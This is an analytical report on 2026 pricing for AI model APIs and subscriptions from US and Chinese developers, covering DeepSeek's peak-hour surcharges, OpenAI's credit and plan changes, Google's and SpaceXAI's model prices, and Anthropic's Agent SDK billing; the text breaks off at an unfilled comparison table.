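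Hydrogen will soon lose part of its advantage. From 12 January, Google Cloud plans to charge 1.25 times the input price for caching text on Hydrogen and Neon, as OpenAI already does. At that rate, the session would cost $40.50 on Hydrogen if it cached all its new input.

### Google's other charges

On 1 July, Google Cloud began charging 10% more for requests outside its global service to generally available models from Gemini 3 onwards. Customers may need to send requests this way if their data has to stay in a particular region. For them, the price of 3.5 Flash, an existing model, rose from $1.50/$9 to $1.65/$9.90, though the increase only matched Anthropic's regional surcharge.

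By October, Google was charging about $0.034 to generate a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image with Nano Banana 2.1, down from $0.067 with the previous version, Nano Banana 2. Text prices rose from $0.50/$3 to $1.50/$7.50, but a prompt of a few hundred tokens costs far less than the image.

Google also offers limited free use of its Flash models, so a small developer testing an idea may pay nothing. In return, Google may use what free users send to improve its products. According to TrustList, Google offers Hydrogen at half the standard price through an invitation-only service called Contributor, which gives Google the same right. Carbon and Neon have no free version, according to Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing*.

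### Grok

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July at $2/$6. Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", according to Axios' *Scoop*. Anthropic charged $5/$25 for Opus 4.8 at the time, so Grok 4.5 cost 60% less for input and 76% less for output. SpaceXAI said Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 on several tests but did not claim it matched the largest new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

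Grok's output price is three times its input price, whereas Anthropic's is five times, so Grok compares best on jobs that produce a lot of text. With 200,000 tokens of uncached input and 20,000 of output, Grok 4.5 cost $0.52, 13% less than Sonnet 5 at $0.60. With the same input and 100,000 tokens of output, Grok 4.5 cost $1.00, 29% less than Sonnet 5 at $1.40.

The new models cost more than the one before them. CostBench's *xAI Grok API Price History*, a dated record of SpaceXAI's price page, lists $1.25 to $2.50 per million tokens for Grok 4.3 on 23 May and $2 to $6 for Grok 4.6 on 20 August. If the lower figure in each pair is for input and the higher for output, the input price rose 60% and the output price 140%. The 200,000-token job with the shorter output would have cost $0.30 on Grok 4.3.

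SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August at the same price as Grok 4.5. In July, Grok 4.5 and OpenAI's Luna had the same output price, but after OpenAI cut Luna's price, SpaceXAI was charging five times as much for output and ten times as much for input. Luna was OpenAI's smallest model and did not compete with Grok 4.6 for all the same work, but SpaceXAI evidently saw no need to cut its own prices.

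This appears to conflict with AFP's report of 10 August that SpaceXAI had cut the price of some Grok models. CostBench recorded a large fall in May, when the highest rate on the page went from $30 to $2.50. But SpaceXAI had replaced a list of several models with Grok 4.3 alone, and CostBench warns that such differences can reflect a changed line-up rather than a new price for the same product. CostBench has no record between 23 May and 20 August, so it cannot rule out a cut to another Grok model in that period. But the price per token rose for customers who moved from Grok 4.3 to the newer models.

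SpaceXAI also has a reason not to sell Grok too cheaply. Axios reported that the company trained Grok 4.5 on the same computing capacity that it leases to Anthropic and Google, and that it might have to choose between using that capacity itself and renting it out. If it uses the capacity to serve Grok, the rent it gives up is part of the cost of each token.

### Lower prices and cheaper models

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 at a low price rather than cutting the price of an existing model. Most of Google's and SpaceXAI's price changes also came with new models, several of which cost more than their predecessors.

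| Model | Date (2026) | Old price | New price | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | $1.25/$2.50 (Grok 4.3) | $2/$6 | More expensive successor |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | $1.50/$9 (3.5 Flash) | $1.50/$7.50 | Cheaper successor, output only |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July | $0.25/$1.50 (3.1 Flash-Lite) | $0.30/$2.50 | More expensive successor |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Mid-August | $1.50/$7.50 | $0.75/$3.75 | Temporary discount |
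| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Mid-August | $1.50/$7.50 (3.6 Flash, list) | $0.75/$3.75 | Introductory price |
| Grok 4.6 | August | $2/$6 (Grok 4.5) | $2/$6 | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | $0.75/$3.75 (3.7 Flash) | $0.75/$3.75 | Introductory price, unchanged |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | $2/$12 (3.1 Pro, shorter prompts) | $2/$10 | Introductory price |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | $0.75/$3.75 (3.8 Flash) | $1.50/$7.50 | More expensive until January, then equal |
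| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | 1 December | $2/$10 | $4/$20 | End of introductory price |

Of the five US companies, only OpenAI was confirmed to have cut the standard input and output prices of existing models, Luna and Terra, with no end date. Google's discount on 3.6 Flash, like OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 Sol, was temporary. Anthropic's only cut to an existing model was for cache hits on Sonnet 5.5. Apart from the Grok reductions that AFP mentioned, SpaceXAI and Meta competed by launching new models.

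## Published prices: the Chinese models of mid-2026

Some Chinese models were not cheap in the summer of 2026, and several became more expensive while US prices were falling. In August DeepSeek raised the output price of V4-Pro, its best model, from $0.87 to as much as $3.96 per million tokens. Moonshot AI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, 50% more than Anthropic charged for Sonnet 5. DeepSeek later released a cheaper model, V4.1-Flash, in September, and Moonshot later released Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 for input and $10 for output.

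### Prices at the end of August

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists two rates for each model. The peak rate applies on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, and the rate at all other times is half that. The table compares these rates with the prices of Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and gives the cost of a job with 200,000 uncached input tokens and 20,000 output tokens.

| Model | Developer | Price | Cost of the job |
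|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $3/$15 | $0.90 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | $1.40/$4.40 | $0.37 |
| V4-Pro, peak | DeepSeek | $1.32/$3.96 | $0.34 |
| V4-Pro, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.66/$1.98 | $0.17 |
| V4-Flash, peak | DeepSeek | $0.44/$1.32 | $0.11 |
| V4-Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.22/$0.66 | $0.06 |

The job costs almost 16 times as much on Kimi K3 as on V4-Flash at off-peak rates, so there is no single "Chinese price." Quality explains part of the spread. According to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026), V4-Pro scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, level with GLM-5.2 and behind Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. V4-Pro also costs about the same as GLM-5.2 at peak hours. DeepSeek said that V4-Pro trailed Kimi K3 in most tests.

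Cached input widens the price gap. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for cache hits on Kimi K3, a tenth of its price for new input and the same discount that OpenAI and Anthropic gave on GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5. DeepSeek charges about a thirtieth of its new-input price. The long agent session from the earlier sections, with 90 million cached tokens, would cost $87 on Kimi K3 and $12.54 on V4-Pro at off-peak rates.

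DeepSeek published the V4 weights in April under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, according to *DeepSeek V4*, a summary of the company's announcement. GLM-5.2 is also open-weight. On 21 August DeepSeek added an experimental version of V4-Flash that accepts images, at the same prices as the text model. The model converts each image into tokens, which DeepSeek bills as input.

### The May discount and the June price war

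DeepSeek's list price for V4-Pro in April was $1.74/$3.48, but a 75% promotional discount cut it to $0.435/$0.87. The promotion was due to end on 31 May. On 22 May DeepSeek announced that it would make the lower price permanent, as Zhang reported in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*.

Customers already paying DeepSeek's promotional price saw no change in their bills, but they avoided a fourfold increase at the end of the month. Sonnet 5 customers similarly avoided a smaller increase in September. Unlike Anthropic, whose increase had never taken effect, DeepSeek also lowered its official list price.

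On 5 August, Zieminski (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, found several price-comparison websites still listing the old price of $1.74/$3.48, four times what DeepSeek was charging. A comparison using those figures would have made the gap between Chinese and US prices look much smaller than it was.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent responded to DeepSeek's decision with price cuts of their own, according to *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026), which describes rivals undercutting each other to win market share. *DeepSeek breaks China's AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (The Next Web, 2026) also lists Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax among the companies that DeepSeek had drawn into the price war over the previous year. Tencent Cloud halved its prices for MiniMax-M3 in the same month.

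### The surcharge planned for July

DeepSeek was the first to start raising prices again. On 29 June it told API customers by email that it would double the price of its V4 models during peak hours, to distribute resources better and make the service more stable. The price of output would rise from 6 yuan to 12 yuan ($1.77) per million tokens on V4-Pro, and from 2 yuan to 4 on V4-Flash. Prices at other times would stay the same.

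DeepSeek had already varied its prices by time of day for its earlier V3 and R1 models, although The Next Web called this the first time it had done so. An older version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives a discount of 50% on V3 and 75% on R1 between 16:30 and 00:30 UTC, which is 00:30 to 08:30 in Beijing. The new scheme charged more during Chinese office hours instead of offering a discount at night.

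Reports differ on whether the surcharge began in July. DeepSeek had planned to introduce it with the full release of V4, which it expected in mid-July. *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* (Xu, 2026) reported on 6 August that the surcharge had begun on that schedule.

DeepSeek had still not introduced peak pricing on 5 August. Zieminski recorded that the company's price list that day described it as a policy DeepSeek "will soon adopt", on a date to be announced later. The full release of V4 was also late. DeepSeek put the official version of V4-Flash into public beta on 31 July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026), and the official V4-Pro followed on 13 August. When V4-Pro appeared in DeepSeek's documentation, TechNode found it listed at the old flat rate of $0.87 for output.

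In its release notice for V4-Pro, DeepSeek (2026) introduced peak and off-peak rates starting at 16:00 UTC on 16 August (midnight in Beijing). Customers paid flat rates until then. The rates that took effect were much higher than those in the June email, so nobody paid the surcharge DeepSeek first planned.

### The August increase

DeepSeek had warned customers on 6 August to expect a "significant" increase, without giving figures. A week later it published them.

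| Price per million tokens | Until 16 August | Off-peak from 17 August | Peak from 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, cache hit | $0.003625 | $0.022 | $0.044 |
| V4-Pro, new input | $0.435 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4-Pro, output | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |
| V4-Flash, cache hit | $0.0028 | $0.007 | $0.014 |
| V4-Flash, new input | $0.14 | $0.22 | $0.44 |
| V4-Flash, output | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |

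Caixin Global put the increase at up to 1,100% in its headline. That figure is correct, but it applies only to cached input on V4-Pro at peak hours, which went from 0.025 yuan to 0.3 yuan. 钟 (2026) reported both this increase and the 350% increase in V4-Pro's peak output price in *DeepSeek-V4系列正式商用，峰谷分级定价今日生效、高峰时段价格翻倍*, on the Chinese technology site IT168. The peak price of uncached input on V4-Pro rose by 200%.

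Cached input had been almost free, so no customer's whole bill rose by 1,100%. Before the increase, the 90 million cached tokens in the long agent session cost $0.33, about 5% of the $6.42 total. At the new rates, the session costs $25.08 at peak times, nearly four times as much, and $12.54 off-peak, almost double.

DeepSeek also raised its off-peak rates, so APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to models, warned its customers not to read the second figure as a discount on the old price. The new off-peak rates for output were even higher than the peak rates in the June plan. On V4-Pro, off-peak output was priced at 13.5 yuan, compared with the 12 yuan DeepSeek had proposed for peak hours.

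The increase fell mainly on customers in China. Peak hours take up only 35 of the 168 hours in a week, but they cover most of a Beijing working day. In New York during the summer, they run from 9 p.m. to midnight and from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m., so an American company whose staff use V4-Pro during office hours pays off-peak rates rather than the widely reported $3.96. European companies pay peak rates for part of their working day, from 8 a.m. to noon in Copenhagen. A company whose usage is spread evenly around the clock pays an average of about $2.39 for output on V4-Pro.

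DeepSeek first planned to apply peak rates every day, and IT168 still described them as daily on 17 August. DeepSeek's price list later limited them to Monday to Friday, which shortens the peak period by 14 hours a week.

DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent in May but ended it less than three months later. From 17 August, V4-Pro output at peak hours cost 14% more than the original April list price, though new input still cost 24% less. DeepSeek evidently used "permanent" to mean only that it had not set an end date, and it reserves the right to adjust its prices at any time.

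Customers did get better models than those DeepSeek had launched in April. DeepSeek had retrained V4-Flash without changing its size, and Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a product page from a company that hosts the model, rates the new version well above the April previews of both V4-Flash and V4-Pro. If that rating is right, a customer using the V4-Pro preview at $0.435/$0.87 could switch to the new V4-Flash at $0.22/$0.66 off-peak and get better results for less. But DeepSeek had already sold the new V4-Flash for two weeks at $0.14/$0.28, so the improvement alone does not explain the higher price.

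Rai (2026) noted in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that even after the increase, V4-Pro's output price was far below the $50 Anthropic charged for Fable 5. Among the cheaper models, however, V4-Flash at peak hours now cost slightly more than OpenAI's Luna per token of output and more than twice as much per token of new input.

### Increases at other Chinese developers

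Moonshot's increase was almost as steep as DeepSeek's, though it came with a new model. Kimi K2.6 had cost $0.95/$4, and Kimi K3 cost more than three times as much for input and almost four times as much for output. The 200,000-token job would have cost $0.27 on K2.6, compared with $0.90 on K3. OpenAI and Anthropic had also charged more for their new flagships that spring.

Kimi K3's price also matched what Anthropic had planned to charge for Sonnet 5. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* cited Kimi K3's $15 as an example of a price still well above DeepSeek's. By then, prices at the top of the Chinese market had moved far from those at the bottom.

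Zhipu had raised its API prices three times by early August, and Tencent Cloud had raised its prices twice, according to Xu, who attributed the increases to rising costs across the industry in China. Both companies also appear in accounts of the price war. A company can discount one model to win users while charging more for another that is in short supply. Tencent Cloud also sells other developers' models, so it can lower the price of MiniMax-M3 and still raise the price of something else.

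The June discounts were real, but they are a poor guide to how Chinese prices moved over the whole year. By late August, a buyer who had chosen V4-Pro in June for its low price was paying two to four times as much for the same agent work. Someone who upgraded from Kimi K2.6 to K3 faced a similar increase.

### Cheaper models from September

DeepSeek reversed much of the August increase within four weeks. On 10 September it released V4.1-Flash and retired V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists off-peak prices of $0.15/$0.60, with cache hits at $0.003. Peak rates were again twice as high.

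Cached input cost 57% less than it did with V4-Flash in late August, new input 32% less and output 9% less. Both input prices were almost back to their levels before the August increase, but output still cost more than twice as much as it had then. The table shows the effect on the cost of the long agent session.

| Model | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash until 16 August | $2.21 | $2.21 |
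| V4-Flash from 17 August | $4.15 | $8.30 |
| V4.1-Flash from 10 September | $2.97 | $5.94 |
| V4-Pro until 16 August | $6.42 | $6.42 |
| V4-Pro from 17 August | $12.54 | $25.08 |

The change was greatest for V4-Pro customers. DeepSeek said that tests by several parties had shown V4.1-Flash to be better than V4-Pro in performance, cost and speed, and from 14 September it sent all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and charged V4.1-Flash prices. The cost of the session fell by 76% for customers who did nothing. Compared with the cost before the August increase, it was now less than half as much at off-peak hours and 7% lower at peak hours. The $3.96 price that had made headlines lasted only four weeks.

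Customers of DeepSeek's own API had to accept this cheaper successor. Franzen found that early outside tests gave more support to the claim of better value than to a clear lead in intelligence. Anyone who preferred V4-Pro could look for another host, since its weights were public. DeepSeek said the arrangement would last until it launched V4.1-Pro, but its list of releases (DeepSeek, 2026) still didn't include that model in mid-November.

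Investors saw the new prices as a threat to other Chinese developers. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 8% in Hong Kong on the day of the release, and Alibaba's by more than 2%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026). Moonshot's prices also fell later in the year with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which costs $2/$10, a third less per token than K3 and the same as the US models Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

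### Why Chinese developers could charge less

Model design is the best-documented reason. DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, so each token passes through only a small part of the network. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion, less than 5%, for each token. The computing needed to produce a token depends mainly on the smaller number.

DeepSeek has also reduced the computing and memory needed for long inputs. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, which takes up scarce memory on the chips. According to DeepSeek's April figures, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs about 27% of the computing per token and about 10% of the cache that the company's previous model, V3.2, needed. In June, DeepSeek also presented DSpark, a system that predicts several tokens ahead and has the main model check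 them together. The company said this sped up responses by as much as 85%.

V4.1-Flash is an example of such savings leading to lower prices. DeepSeek (2026) credited its price cuts to a design that uses 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, with a KV cache that needs a quarter of the chip memory and an eighth of the disk storage of the previous generation's. Cached input prices fell the most, followed by new input prices, while output prices hardly changed. This pattern matches the design changes, which makes DeepSeek's explanation credible. However, the explanation compares DeepSeek's models only with its own earlier ones, so it cannot show how much cheaper they are to run than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

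Outside hosts' prices are a better check, because the hosts pay to run a model but not to train it. Doubleword sells V4-Flash at $0.09/$0.18, less than DeepSeek charged even before the August increase. Unless Doubleword is selling at a loss to attract customers, V4-Flash must cost less than that to run. By early October, 31 providers were selling V4.1-Flash, according to ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). One of them, InferenceNet, charged $0.045/$0.30, less than a third of DeepSeek's off-peak price for input and half its price for output.

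DeepSeek still charges less for cached input, at $0.003 per million tokens off-peak compared with InferenceNet's $0.015. The agent session with 90 million cached tokens costs $2.40 on InferenceNet and $2.97 on DeepSeek's API. With 400 million cached tokens, it costs $7.05 on InferenceNet and $3.90 on DeepSeek. Keeping so much text ready for reuse takes a large storage system, which may be why smaller hosts charge more for it. DeepSeek invites companies that plan to run the model on 2,000 chips with a storage cluster to contact it.

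Training costs also affect prices. A developer pays them once, before it sells anything, and recovers them from the margin between its price and the cost of running the model, so a developer that spent less on training can accept a thinner margin. US officials have accused Chinese developers of saving on training through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If this is true, it helps explain how a Chinese developer could come close to US quality on a smaller budget. It does not explain why the finished model is cheap to run, and the prices of outside hosts suggest that running costs matter a great deal.

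Some of the low prices may also have been too low to last. If DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity, as an industry insider told Global Times, they would have left very little to pay for chips.

### Why prices rose

DeepSeek said in August that it was adopting peak pricing "to allocate resources more reasonably" and to encourage users to schedule their work accordingly, a cautious way of citing a shortage of computing power. It had been more direct about its service failures, which it blamed on demand for computing power exceeding supply and on systems that were not resilient enough. An outage on 22 July lasted about four hours.

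DeepSeek also limited each account to 500 simultaneous requests on V4-Pro and 2,500 on V4-Flash, so it was rationing access directly as well as through prices. Chips were also becoming more expensive to rent. The Next Web reported that Amazon had raised its rental prices during a memory shortage.

A shortage also explains how DeepSeek could raise prices when anyone could host its models. Before August, DeepSeek charged $2.21 for the long agent session on V4-Flash. After the increase it charged $4.15 at its cheapest hours, while the same session would cost $3.06 at Doubleword's prices, so customers had a reason to leave. If DeepSeek could not serve all the customers it had, losing some of them to other hosts would have eased the shortage, though the same increase would have been a mistake for a company trying to keep its market share.

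Scarcity at busy times cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also raised prices for nights and weekends. Rai pointed to the company's finances as another motive. DeepSeek was raising a large amount of money and preparing to go public, possibly before the end of the year. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, would have to satisfy investors for the first time while paying for costly data centres. That motive explains the higher off-peak prices better than a plan to move work into quiet hours, because the June proposal would have been enough to shift demand.

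The September prices are evidence that the shortage was the main cause. DeepSeek lowered its prices once it had a model that could serve more users with the same equipment, although it could have kept the August rates and the extra profit. But it still charged more than twice the July price for output, and it kept peak pricing.

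## Subscriptions and usage limits

Google and OpenAI lowered some subscription prices between April and June 2026, before the summer's API price cuts. From July, most changes were to how much use a plan included. Some business customers moved from fixed fees to paying for what they used.

### Lower fees in the spring

Google lowered the price of AI Ultra, its top plan, from $250 to $200 a month at its I/O conference in May. Google (2026) said subscribers would keep the same features, including a usage limit 20 times that of the AI Pro plan, which costs $19.99. It also introduced a $100 version of AI Ultra with five times Pro's limit. 9to5Google (2026) reported that in June Google cut AI Plus, its cheapest paid plan, to $4.99 and doubled its storage. AI Plus had cost $7.99 in May, according to The Decoder's *Google overhauls its AI subscriptions at I/O 2026* (2026).

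OpenAI had moved first, lowering the price of annual ChatGPT Business plans from $25 to $20 per seat per month on 2 April, according to its *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026). A week later it added a $100 Pro plan between the $20 Plus plan and the $200 Pro plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026) noted that Anthropic already sold Claude Max for $100.

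All of this looks like US companies matching one another. PhoneArena's *Google just shook up its AI plans* called the Ultra cut a "correction", because Google had been charging $250 while its rivals charged at most $200. Google's $100 and $200 plans also offered five and 20 times the limit of its $20 plan, the same multiples as OpenAI's.

### More use for the same fee

Subscribers get more work for the same price if each task uses less of their allowance. OpenAI's 30 July change to Luna and Terra had this effect in Codex, its programming agent, and in ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. Codex and ChatGPT Work share one allowance, which OpenAI measures in credits.

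Credit rates fell by the same percentages as API prices, so a quota goes five times as far on Luna after its 80% cut and 1.25 times as far on Terra after its 20% cut. A dollar's worth of API use at list prices equaled 25 credits shortly before the change, when Vaughan (2026) recorded the rates in *The Shared Agentic Credit Pool*, and still did at the start of December, according to OpenAI's credit table. The table below shows how many jobs 1,000 credits would cover if each used 200,000 tokens of uncached input and 20,000 of output.

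| Model | Credits per million tokens before (input/output) | Credits after 30 July | Jobs before | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25/150 | 5/30 | 125 | 625 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.5/375 | 50/300 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 125/750 | 125/750 | 25 | 25 |

OpenAI's table covers business and education plans, so it doesn't directly show that $20 Plus subscribers got the same increase, but message limits suggest they did. In July, Plus allowed 50 to 280 Luna messages every five hours, depending on task size. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* page from the autumn lists 250 to 2,000. The lower limit rose exactly fivefold, while the range for Sol barely changed.

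Few subscribers got five times as much out of their plan, because few used only Luna. A subscriber who had used half of the allowance on Luna and half on Sol could now do the same work with 60% of it, while one who had used a tenth on Luna and the rest on Sol needed 92%. Moving work from Sol to Luna saved more, since a job that took 40 credits on Sol took 1.6 on Luna.

The August discount on Sol, by contrast, applied only to credits that customers bought on top of their plan. OpenAI reduced Sol's rate for these to 100 credits for input and 500 for output, but the discount did not increase the use included in the plan.

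### Time limits

OpenAI also limits how fast subscribers can use their allowance. Until July, Codex had both a weekly limit and a five-hour one, so a programmer could be locked out with most of the week's quota unused. OpenAI lifted the five-hour limit on 12 July. Vaughan pointed out that this let subscribers use their weekly allowance sooner but did not increase it. OpenAI brought the five-hour limit back for Plus on 25 August, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*.

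When a temporary offer ends, subscribers can get less usage for the same price. OpenAI launched the $100 plan with ten times the Codex use of Plus, then cut it to the standard five times on 1 June without changing the price. Vaughan (2026), in *The June 2026 Coding Agent Billing Reset*, calculated that the limit for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, fell from 160–800 messages every five hours to 80–400.

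### OpenAI's reversal on the $200 plan

On 29 September OpenAI announced that it would halve the Codex and Work allowance of its $200 plan a month later without changing the price. This would double the plan's price per unit of use. OpenAI also launched a $500 plan on the day of the announcement (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*).

OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* says the lower allowance was meant "to reflect our increasingly efficient models". For some customers, the greater efficiency more than makes up for the cut. GPT-6.1 Sol needs 15 credits for the job in the table, compared with 40 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so 500 credits on the new model cover 33 jobs, up from the 25 that 1,000 credits covered on the old one. But a customer who wanted OpenAI's best model, GPT-6 Astra, which needs 75 credits for the job, would have been able to run only half as many jobs on half the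 allowance.

OpenAI dropped the plan on 29 October, the day before the change was due. Thibault Sottiaux, the executive who announced the reversal, credited customers' "kind feedback" (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). Sottiaux also said that OpenAI was doubling the limits on all three Pro plans and on Business Premium, its more expensive business seat.

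The allowance doubled on the $100 and $500 plans, but not for many $200 subscribers. According to OpenAI's updated help page, existing $200 subscribers with the old, higher allowance kept it, while OpenAI raised newer ones, who had signed up on the reduced allowance, to the same level. The allowance on the $20 Plus plan did not increase.

Customers on the $100 plan gained the most. In July their plan allowed five times as much use as Plus and the $200 plan allowed 20 times as much, so the $200 plan gave twice as much use per dollar. If those multiples still held in the autumn, OpenAI's original proposal would have made use per dollar equal by cutting the $200 plan to ten times Plus, and the reversal made it equal by raising the $100 plan to ten times instead. OpenAI has not published the exact allowances.

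OpenAI has since given subscribers to the $200 plan access to GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex at Ultrafast speed, which it had reserved for the $500 plan in October. Until the end of December, Fast mode on business seats uses credits at the standard rate instead of the usual double rate.

### Anthropic's plan for the Agent SDK

Heavy users can get usage worth far more than the price of their subscription. FinOps LLM's *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026) measured 27 weekly Codex allowances and found that a full week on the $20 Plus plan was worth a median of $67 at API prices, or about $290 a month. The $200 plan would be worth about $5,800 a month if its weekly limit is 20 times as high, which FinOps LLM assumed but did not measure. Providers can afford to offer such plans because most people use only a fraction of their allowance, though software that runs day and night can use all of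 it.

Anthropic tried to deal with this in May. Subscribers could run agents built with its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building automated agents on Claude, within the ordinary limits of their plans. On 13 May Anthropic announced that from 15 June it would count this use separately. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that works with Claude, told its customers that one pool would cover Anthropic's own tools and another would cover the SDK and third-party software. Anthropic would charge API rates for the second pool and give subscribers a monthly credit towards it equal to the price of their plan.

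The long agent session from the earlier sections costs $145 at the prices of Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's main model for demanding work. A Claude Max subscriber's $100 monthly credit would not have covered one such session.

Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, the day it was due to start. It told subscribers in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* that nothing had changed "for now". The only reason it gave was that it was revising the plan to "better support how users build with Claude subscriptions". Anthropic had previously justified charging more on grounds of capacity. In April Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and API.

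Others suggested market reasons for the pause. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica, whose report JL reposted in *Anthropic "Pauses" Planned Token-Based Billing For Claude Agent SDK*, noted that a similar change had just shocked GitHub Copilot users and that Anthropic was preparing to go public. JL added that customers were turning to cheaper models such as DeepSeek's. Anthropic may also have been responding to expected price cuts from OpenAI, though OpenAI did not make them until more than six weeks later. Anthropic mentioned none of these reasons, so they are guesses, but the timing suggests that it feared losing customers.

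Anthropic brought back the monthly credits on 7 October, adding API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Subscribers could spend them on the Agent SDK or anything else that runs through the API. The credit planned in May would have replaced agents' access through a subscription, but the October credits were in addition to it. Usage by agents that sign in with a subscription still counts against its ordinary limits.

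### Businesses that pay by use

Anthropic did go ahead with a similar change for business customers, moving them to a fee for each seat plus usage at API rates, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*. A seat costs $10 a month for non-technical staff and $20 for those who use Claude Code, with no discount on usage.

An employee who uses $2 worth of tokens in a month costs the company $12. A programmer who runs two of the long agent sessions on Opus 5 costs $310, of which only $20 is the seat fee. Bills therefore become harder to predict, and they rise most for the companies that use agents most. These companies also benefit directly when API prices fall. The same programmer costs about $216 on Opus 5.5.

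GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, switched its Copilot assistant to token-based billing around the start of June, and many users quickly reached their new limits. OpenAI is moving some large customers from credits to charges in dollars per token, according to its rate card for those agreements. The credits already varied with use, so only the billing unit changes. OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at $100 to $200 per developer per month, five to ten times the price of a standard business seat.

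OpenAI did the opposite with smaller companies. In April it began selling Codex seats with no fixed fee or usage limit, billed by the token, but it stopped offering them to new Business customers on 24 June. Those customers now choose between a standard seat at $20 a month and a Premium seat at $100 a month, both billed annually, according to OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*. They can buy credits if they reach their usage limit.

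Google's consumer plans have moved partway towards metering. In May Google replaced daily limits on the number of prompts with limits on computing, so a long coding request uses more of the allowance than a short question. PhoneArena warned that Google could shrink the allowance without anyone noticing, because subscribers can't easily check how much computing a prompt needs. The Ultra plan's limit is set at 20 times Pro's, so lowering Pro's limit would also lower Ultra's.

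### Chinese and US plans

Moonshot's subscriptions cost almost exactly as much as the US companies'. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's site for its models, listed four paid plans in July at $19, $39, $99 and $199 a month. The table compares them with the main US plans for individuals.

| Price level | Moonshot | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $5 | | | AI Plus, $4.99 | |
| About $20 | Moderato, $19 | Plus, $20 | AI Pro, $19.99 | |
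| About $40 | Allegretto, $39 | | | |
| About $100 | Allegro, $99 | Pro 100, $100 | AI Ultra, $100 | Claude Max, $100 |
| About $200 | Vivace, $199 | Pro 200, $200 | AI Ultra, $200 | |
| $500 | | Pro 500, $500 | | |

At three of these levels, Moonshot undercuts its US rivals by about a dollar. Customers who pay for a year in advance save more, because the four plans then cost the equivalent of $15, $31, $79 and $159 a month. OpenAI doesn't sell its Pro plans annually, so a year of Vivace costs $492 less than a year of Pro 200.

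What the plans include is harder to compare. Moonshot's $19 plan runs two agent tasks at once and keeps up to ten scheduled tasks. The $99 and $199 plans run four at once and, unlike the cheaper plans, allow chats of up to a million tokens. Moonshot says the more expensive plans come with more agent credits but gives no figures, while OpenAI and Google express their limits mainly as multiples of a cheaper plan, so a buyer can only find out which plan includes more by trying both on the same work.

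Zhipu is the company that competes on subscription price, though its $3 entry-level plan is only $2 cheaper than Google's AI Plus after the June cut. As with Moonshot, a programmer can't tell from the fee alone how many hours of work it buys.

Moonshot's prices make it unlikely that cheap Chinese subscriptions in general pushed US fees down. The company charged US prices for access to a model that came close to Claude on some tasks, and it priced its API similarly.

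## What the same work costs on US and Chinese models

At the list prices of 31 August 2026, OpenAI's Luna and DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost roughly the same per token. Among the more powerful models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost more than Anthropic's Sonnet 5 but less than Opus 5. In tests that account for how many tokens each model uses, DeepSeek's models were far cheaper than US ones in early summer, but most of that gap had closed by September.

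### The bill for one workload

Suppose a company sends a model 10 million tokens of uncached input in a month and gets 2 million tokens of output back.

| Model | Developer | Price | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
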